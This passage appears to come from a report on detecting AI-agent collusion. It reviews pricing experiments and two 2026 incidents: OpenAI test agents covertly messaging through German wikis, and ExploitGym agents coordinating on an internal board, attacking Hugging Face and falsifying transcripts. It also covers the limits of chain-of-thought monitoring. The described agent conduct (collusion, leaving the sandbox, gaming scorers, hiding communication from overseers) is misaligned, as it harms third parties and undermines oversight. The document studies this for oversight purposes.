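| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

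The GPT sellers earned low profits because, in most runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. An overseer who looked only at profits would mistake this for a competitive market.

Across all runs, mixed markets earned 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the seven mixtures differed significantly from the single-model markets on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The four-model market is the strongest candidate for an exception, because its profits were lower by almost the same amount in both batches of runs.

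In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) mixed different language models in an auction with five buyers and five sellers. They define collusion as open or tacit coordination combined with prices above the competitive level, which they put at $90. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, and a group of three GPT and two Claude sellers at $89.37. The three margins of error overlap and all include $90.

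Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Each buyer valued a lot at $100 and each seller at $80, and each could trade one lot per round. At any price in between, everyone who wanted to trade could, and no seller gained by undercutting. The $90 benchmark was the midpoint, so a higher price could have resulted from hard bargaining with the buyers.

### Why high prices survive some mixtures

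Shared weights produce matching prices. In Lee's markets, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in 220 cases each. They set these prices before seeing anyone else's, so the match was pure convergence. It did not benefit the Gemini sellers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and described a stable, cooperative equilibrium in their notes, although each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

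After the opening, each seller's behavior depended on the other sellers. In 14 of the 20 markets that Gemini and Claude shared, they ended with practically equal profits, and Lee notes that such pairs often settled on exactly the same price. Their opening prices were half a unit apart, so a common default cannot explain the matching prices. They reached the same price by watching each other, which sellers can do regardless of which models they run on.

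Shared weights also did not guarantee high prices. Of the 20 all-DeepSeek markets, ten ended near competitive profits, five near monopoly profits and five in between. These runs used the same model, prompt and market, and differed only in their random draws.

In markets that mix models, high prices seem to survive when one model starts high and the others stop cutting their prices early enough. All the models except GPT usually settled, often within 30 periods. After that, Gemini sellers lowered their prices only 22% of the time when a competitor had just undercut them, and Claude sellers only 18%. DeepSeek sellers profited from this. In markets they shared with Gemini, they charged 1.79 on average, compared with Gemini's 1.85, and their profit was higher by more than a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

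The Gemini sellers' behavior would count as conduct against self-interest, but a habit of leaving prices alone explains it better than an agreement that cost them money for 150 periods. Swapping in another supplier's model is also an unreliable remedy, because DeepSeek sellers reached 24% of the way to monopoly profit when competing only with each other and 87% when competing alongside Gemini.

### Changing the partner

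An overseer can also replace an agent's partner to test whether the agent's high price depends on that partner or is the agent's own habit. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with Q-learning programs, most of the high prices disappeared.

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) had four agents trade in pairs, either with the same partner throughout or with a partner redrawn at random after each episode of about 50 rounds. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table in effect set the price, so the main results are about simple learners. Keeping the same partner raised profits by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit (95% confidence interval 20% to 35%).

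The increase was just as large when the agents could not see each other's prices and so could not detect or punish a price cut. They settled at 1.66 with a constant partner and 1.58 with changing partners. The most likely explanation is the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described, but only about half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from it were correct. Whatever the explanation, prices can depend on whether the partner stays the same even when neither agent reacts to the other.

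Arslan and colleagues then paired trained agents with agents they had not trained with, and profits fell by 18% of the same distance. The fall could reflect the loss of a private understanding, but much of it may be the ordinary effect of being paired with a new partner. When simple learners were paired with strangers, those that had trained with several partners also lost 18%, and those that had trained with one lost 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer who replaces an agent's partner should also replace the partners of some agents that nobody suspects, and compare the results.

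In a smaller experiment, language models set the prices themselves, using a record of their last 30 rounds. When the prompt left out the competitor's price, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 earned more with a constant partner than with a changing one in every comparison. Even with a constant partner, though, the smaller version earned little more than random pricing would. When the prompt showed the competitor's price, the results were inconsistent. Mistral-7B earned nearly monopoly profits and OLMo-2-7B about 84%, with constant and changing partners alike. This is consistent with habit, but Arslan and colleagues did not check whether these two models respond to their surroundings at all.

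### When behavior outlasts the partner or the reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, replaced partners in a joint task that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed. Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange messages, and then vote to accept or reject the other's result. A rule allows an agent to accept only after seeing the complete log of the other's work. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message holds 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But each agent earns points when its vote matches whether the other's work was correct, so accepting usually earns more points.

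Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept. Both can accept without coordinating, because each earns the points for its own vote whatever the other does. Two agents may therefore separately learn to ignore a rule that reduces their points. Five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs made an explicit agreement first, but none of the GPT pairs did.

Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time:

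| Condition and measure | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue: both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents know it: both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop and both lose their memory: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop and one agent is new: the remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Rewards stop and one agent is new: the newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

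Pairs that had never received rewards never accepted each other's work, so the reward started the behavior and memory kept it going. When GPT agents could remember only their last five episodes, the behavior died out as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

If an agent keeps behaving the same way after its partner leaves, the behavior no longer depends on the partner, and separating the two agents will not end it. The partner still had some influence here, since the remaining GPT and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer than with their old partner. Telling the GPT agents about the replacement made no difference.

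Replacing a partner cannot reveal how a habit began. Pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's work kept doing so after the rewards stopped, as did pairs that had drifted into the habit. After the chat was deleted from both agents' memories, Gemini pairs with an agreement still accepted each other's work in 96% of episodes, perhaps because they had repeated the terms elsewhere in their notes, compared with 22% for Gemini pairs without one. However, only five Gemini pairs had an agreement, and the deletion had no effect on DeepSeek pairs of either kind.

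When behavior outlasts its reward, an agent's motive also becomes harder to judge from its instructions. In this experiment, an overseer checking after the rewards had stopped would have found no current motive, although the agents were still breaking the rule because of an earlier one. The absence of a current motive is therefore weak evidence that none influenced the agents, unless their memory also contains no trace of an earlier one. In a separate database-search task, however, GPT agents almost completely stopped the rewarded behavior when told that the rewards had ended.

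While rewards continued, the behavior often returned sooner after one agent was replaced than it appeared in pairs of two new agents. It occurred within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced agent and in four of 15 pairs with none. It still returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the new agent was built on a different model. Removing the cause worked much better. When Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, agents could follow the rule and still earn points, and experienced agents accepted faulty work in only two of 135 cases.

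Cahyono also tried replacing sellers in Fish and colleagues' market, using GPT-6-Luna. In three markets, both sellers had settled near the monopoly price. When the original sellers continued, both stayed near that price for all 30 of the following periods (ten in each market). When Cahyono replaced one seller, both were near it in only nine of 30 periods. The new sellers had opened near the highest price mentioned in the prompt, which was above the monopoly price, so the result need not mean that a cartel had broken up. Replacing a partner is informative only if the overseer already knows what a new agent does by itself.

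### Giving the agents a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

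After Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. The match alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price when they compete fully. A wide margin above the wholesale cost would point to something other than competition, but Anthropic describes only the match. Even a wide margin could come from a shared habit of pricing high, unless the agents changed their prices after seeing the board.

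Anthropic discusses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the heading "Failures from conformity", alongside some plain cases of convergence. In one of those cases, 18 of 30 agents that came online at the same time gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could talk to one another, yet they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar agents can therefore fall into a price war together, as well as keep prices high.

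A communication channel does not always raise the profits of the agents that use it. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, GPT-4.1 sellers that could chat asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike. They traded at $90.52 on average, compared with $87.71 without chat, but their total profit was lower ($451 against $613, with wide margins of error). A message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins raised the average trade price much more, to $96.26.

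### Whether artificial markets can tell us anything

Real markets differ from these experimental ones, where demand is usually fixed, no new competitors arrive, and the agents know little besides a table of past results. This objection applies most strongly to the price levels that the studies report, because the prompts usually mention a highest price and the agents may be relying on it. In Lee's markets the allowed range was 0 to 5, and Claude's opening price of 2.50 was exactly in the middle. A different upper limit might have led to quite different prices.

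Comparisons within an experiment are safer. Prices fell when Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's prices from the other, and the market's artificiality cannot explain the fall because the market was just as artificial before. Artificiality also cannot explain the effect of the sentences that Fish and colleagues planted. Nobody could replay a real market with one sentence in a manager's plan changed. Fish and colleagues also found that high prices persisted despite random noise, unequal demand and different kinds of pricing agents, so they do not depend on one idealized market.

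Prices in real markets could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Changing costs and private discounts make competitors harder to watch, which would probably weaken tacit coordination. But deployed agents may have email, shared files or message boards, which most of these experiments ruled out. Evidence from German gas stations suggests that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, although that software predates language model agents.

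The methods are more useful than the numbers to an overseer of particular agents, who can run the same tests on those agents with their actual prompts and should repeat them whenever the model changes. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to be outdated soon, because companies replace them every few months.

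## Messages and stated reasoning as evidence

Most of the market experiments kept sellers from talking to one another. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found places to leave messages, although nobody had given them a place to do so, and two of these incidents left records large enough to study. Unlike matching prices, messages can show that one agent made a proposal and another accepted it, but many of the messages in these records are weaker evidence than that.

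### The posts on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the record in September. OpenAI was giving the agents a timed test that required looking up numbers on public statistics sites. OpenAI meant them only to read the web, but the wikis accepted their edits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how an agent that had reached the fourth question would post the questions it had been asked and its answers, so that an agent still on the second could prepare. The four researchers, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), add that agents also asked for answers and pooled their results.

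The agents' posts on public wikis rule out convergence as a full explanation. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports, for example, that one agent posted a notice naming a backup page while a moderator was deleting pages in June. The notice makes sense only if the agent expected other agents to read it.

Most of the posts show tacit coordination rather than an agreement. The writer acted on what it expected others to do, and the readers acted on what they saw, but neither promised anything. An agent that left answers could seldom expect anything back from the agents that used them, because a typical username was active for about two hours, while a typical page stayed up for about two weeks. A request that another agent answers is closer to an agreement, though it may not commit either agent to anything further.

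The agents' names are poor evidence of who they were. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can type such a name, and the agents copied names from one another. When 20% of the last 30 usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers chose a name containing it. OpenAI's later confirmation of the incident is much better evidence of where the agents came from. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that three posts called the agents as a group a "swarm", which is little evidence of whether the other agents thought of themselves as one.

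### Separating copying from habit

Agents that share a model will use many of the same words whether or not they read each other's posts. De Marzo and colleagues tried to measure how much of the similarity came from copying. They took 17 cases in which two forms compete, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on a page, their model gives the chance that the next agent writes A as:

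P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here μ_A and μ_B are how often an agent writes A or B out of habit, whatever is on the page. If agents wrote only from habit, the page would have no effect, and any matching would be convergence. If they only copied, P(A) would equal ρ. For names coined on the wiki, μ_A + μ_B averages 0.09, which implies that agents copied the page about 91% of the time. For capitalization, number formats and similar conventions, the sum is 0.28, which implies copying about 72% of the time.

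An overseer can use the same reasoning without fitting a model. A term that agents invented during an incident is better evidence of contact than a phrase the base model uses anyway. Even an invented term isn't conclusive, because an agent that saw only "#4" on its page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time.

The wiki's logs do not record what each agent read, which limits what the study can prove. Agents on the same page might have written alike because they usually had the same kind of task and many arrived at about the same time. The quiz game modelled on this wiki avoids the problem because the researchers planted the notes themselves and saw behavior change.

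Crowding is even weaker evidence of a plan, because dozens of agents can gather on one page without any of them having chosen it as a meeting place. When an agent added to a page it had not edited before, that page was among the wiki's last 100 edits 89% of the time. A page that accounted for a fifth of those edits had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen. De Marzo and colleagues simulated newcomers that open a new page 26% of the time and otherwise go to the page of a random edit from the last 100. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages drew at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

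### How the agents reached the same wiki

The posts do not explain how so many agents came to use an obscure German site. Willison suggests that OpenAI may have been training the agents at the time, and that this training may have built knowledge of the wiki into the model, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. If he is right, the later agents converged on the site because of knowledge in their shared weights, but earlier agents' coordination had helped to put that knowledge there.

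Alternatively, the agents may have searched separately for sites that would accept their edits and ended up at the same few places because their searches were similar. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, and Slade Byrd told the magazine that they "tried a variety of venues". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites. The number of sites fits a search somewhat better than agents remembering a single address, but both could have played a part.

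OpenAI could test this by giving the same task to new copies in a sealed replica of the web, with all the agents' posts removed. If many copies still went to that wiki, they would not have needed a message to find it. Running an earlier version of the model as well would help show whether training had taught them the address.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in an internal system, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organizations METR and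 Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained the messages from the internal system and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which gave them much more evidence than the wiki researchers had.

The incident began with agents facing the same problem. The test designers estimated that about 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks tended to look in the same internal system for ways to cheat. Some had started exchanging messages there by the afternoon of July 8. About six hours later another agent, unaware of them, posted a request for help elsewhere in the system, and this became the main message board. So at least two agents separately thought of using the system to communicate.

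The agents' reasoning sometimes shows which similarities came from copying. On July 9 one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later a second agent set one up, apparently without knowing about the first, and reasoned that it was introducing a new convention. Other mailboxes followed the next day, and one agent inspected an existing mailbox before reasoning that it would adopt the convention. The transcripts suggest that two agents each invented the practice and at least one copied it, although on the board all the mailboxes look like one practice spreading.

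Some exchanges were clearly agreements. In one, an agent with the same task as the board's founder but a larger budget asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit and collaborate. The founder sent the notes, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The two agents had learned different things, which gave them a reason to talk. The newcomer went on to direct much of the board's work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to the newcomer.

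Another agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent weighed its remaining budget against the value to the group and apparently went through with it. This record contains a commitment, pressure to keep it and conduct against self-interest. The conduct is weaker evidence of an agreement than the promise is, because the agent believed it had already spoiled its own chance of passing.

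The investigators' software classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas and 19,000 as questions or requests, but fewer than 4,000 as coordination. Shared information could have a large effect. The share of active agents taking part in the move to Hugging Face rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough there. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour labeled 97 as seeking information about how the test scored them, but only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor and 21 as seeking to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). The investigators did not have time to check these labels. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they had the same goal and had seen the same news, although all of them were acting on what others had posted.

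The transcripts have no comparison group. OpenAI selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the board, so the transcripts cannot show how often agents that never found it tried similar things. An overseer would need that figure to work out how much difference the messages made.

An overseer also has to know who sent a message. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted keys, but they signed only 429 messages by July 13, and one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. The investigators used a better method, picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that sent each one.

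Agents other than OpenAI's have also done this. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate runs, most of them of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, used a public code repository as a shared message board. The firm adds that companies may have to hand over such notes in legal discovery.

### Talk without joint conduct

On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, one thread urged agents to form cartels, but nobody has shown that any did. The thread is comparable to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, but there is no known equivalent of the distributors' responses.

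The thread may not even be evidence of what an agent wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* warns that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated". The blog's author had asked his own agent to post and found that its comments were much like the others, so some of the forum's common themes may be what such agents write when someone asks them to post there. To connect the thread with a cartel, an overseer would need to find that agents read it, accepted the idea and then changed their prices, while similar agents that had not read it left theirs unchanged.

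Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a set of experiments to compare what agents say with what they do. A group of agents works on a joint task, such as dividing up software repairs or arranging hospital transfers. The agents exchange messages for several rounds and then make their choices. "Collusion" here means that some of them coordinate to steer the group toward an outcome that conflicts with its joint goal. The researchers call a coalition Δ-collusive if its choices cost the group at least Δ:

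F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ

F is the group's score, and x* stands for the group's normal choices. x_S stands for the coalition's actual choices, and x_rest for the other agents' normal choices. If the group normally scores 100, and replacing two agents' normal choices with their actual ones gives a score of 88, those two agents have reduced the score by 12 points.

This calculation cannot show why the score fell. Two copies of a model that misread the task in the same way could also cost the group 12 points, which would be convergence on a mistake. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also have a language model read the conversation and judge whether it contains collusion. Combining the two measures gives four cases:

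| | Choices favor the coalition | Choices serve the group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages contain a plan to collude | Direct collusion | Collusion on paper |
| Messages contain no such plan | Hidden collusion, tacit coordination or a shared habit | No sign of collusion |

Agents often planned to collude, but their actions did not carry out the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". This can happen because the agents coordinate badly, no available action would achieve the plan, or a safeguard prevents it. An overseer who read only the messages would overestimate the damage. But a failed plan can still be an agreement if the agents accepted it.

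The experiments also test whether agents collude when nobody asks them to. To describe how far an agent has moved away from the joint goal, the researchers treat it as if it were maximizing:

(1 − λ) × the group's objective + λ × the coalition's objective

λ ranges from 0, for an agent that works only for the group, to 1, for one that works only for the coalition. In *unprompted collusion*, the agents' instructions imply a λ of 0 but their behavior implies a higher value. Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it, and most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude.

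The content of agents' private messages matters more than their use of a private channel. In an example from a simulated classroom, an agent without a collusive prompt claims the job of copying posters and suggests that its partner take another job so they don't duplicate work. This could be ordinary teamwork. An agent with a collusive prompt proposes that it and its partner keep pushing the others toward the posters so the two of them can avoid the heavy work. The second message describes a plan to shift work onto the others, and a reply accepting it would be strong evidence of an agreement.

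### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, argue that this reasoning cannot settle whether an agent raised its price because of a competitor or out of habit. They had agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents tended toward what the paper calls tacit collusion, meaning high prices without communication, even when their prompts told them not to collude. The paper's use of the term could include convergence.

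The researchers then steered the agents' reasoning, which raised prices from near the competitive level to well above it. Language models used to judge the reasoning detected no corresponding change. Riemer and colleagues conclude that companies should have to certify their agents based on their behavior in realistic tests before letting them make market decisions. They think the burden of proof should fall on the companies because the agents' instructions and reasoning may not reveal any intention to collude.

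The experiment shows that innocent-looking reasoning can accompany high prices. Reasoning may still be useful evidence, since researchers deliberately altered these agents and the judges may have missed something that another method would find. Behavioral tests are also better at finding high prices than at explaining them. An agent could fail certification because it responds to its competitors or because its base model always prices high, and these causes need different remedies.

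The strongest argument for reading agents' reasoning comes from the Hugging Face incident. Wijk and colleagues found agents stating that the attack was outside their task and explaining why they would join it anyway. One noted that its task was impossible, then said very clearly that it was acting on what others did: "peers doing it. We should continue." Reasoning also helped explain the mailboxes and the promised experiment.

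In places, the reasoning was more trustworthy than the record of actions. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though as far as the investigators could tell, these falsifications were all small tests. But the agents did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, which sometimes described the tampering.

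The earlier experiments also show a loose connection between what agents write and what they do. Planted sentences about price wars changed GPT-4's prices, but a reward for matching changed models' reasoning much more than their choices. The reasoning of newer models may also reveal less. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the reasoning of its model Astra revealed substantially less about potential misbehavior than its predecessor's did.

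Stated reasoning can therefore support a suspicion of coordination much better than it can remove one, because even a fully readable record may not reveal that the agents shared an intention. If 30% of coordinating agents and 1% of other agents mention an intention to match their competitors, finding such a statement multiplies the odds of coordination by 30. Not finding one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, which would lower a 50% probability of coordination only to 41%.

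The reader of the reasoning can also introduce errors. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they could not rule out that some readers had misled them. An overseer should have people check a sample and, where possible, use a different model from the one the agents under review run on, although different models also share many errors.

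### What counts as an agreement, and what silence is worth

A message is good evidence of an agreement if it accepts a proposal or makes a promise, and if the overseer can trace it to the agent that supposedly sent it. Later conduct that follows the terms strengthens the evidence. An agent that reads an invitation to a joint plan and then carries out its part has arguably accepted, even if it never says so, but silence alone should not count as acceptance. On the Hugging Face board, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The announcement shows what that agent intended, but not that any other agent had agreed to the step or even read the announcement.

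If an agent only uses or copies a post, this shows that the post influenced it. For example, the agent may take an answer from a wiki page, adopt a term that another agent coined, or join an attack after reading about a breakthrough. It has not promised anything by doing so, and the agent that wrote the post may have stopped running long before. If the overseer cannot show that the later agent could have seen the earlier post, even influence is uncertain, because both agents may have written the same thing out of habit.

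Finding no messages is much weaker evidence than finding some. In the earlier example of two pricing agents, the overseer had a 50% chance of finding messages proposing prices if there was an agreement, and a 2% chance otherwise. Suppose that this time the overseer finds none. The last column shows the result if the logs are so complete that an agreement would have left such messages 95% of the time:

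| Explanation | After the price records | No messages, ordinary logs | No messages, nearly complete logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 29% | 17% | 2% |
| Tacit coordination | 58% | 68% | 80% |
| Convergence | 13% | 15% | 18% |

With nearly complete logs, silence almost rules out an agreement, but it only lowers the chance that the agents are coordinating at all from 87% to 82%, because tacit coordination needs no messages. An overseer can infer from silence that closing a channel is probably the wrong remedy, but not that the agents act independently.

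Few overseers will have such complete logs. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through that internal system, but agents also shared files on outside services. On the German wiki, the moderator eventually deleted almost every page. The posts are available today because the wiki's operator still had the server logs and helped the researchers recover the posts from them.
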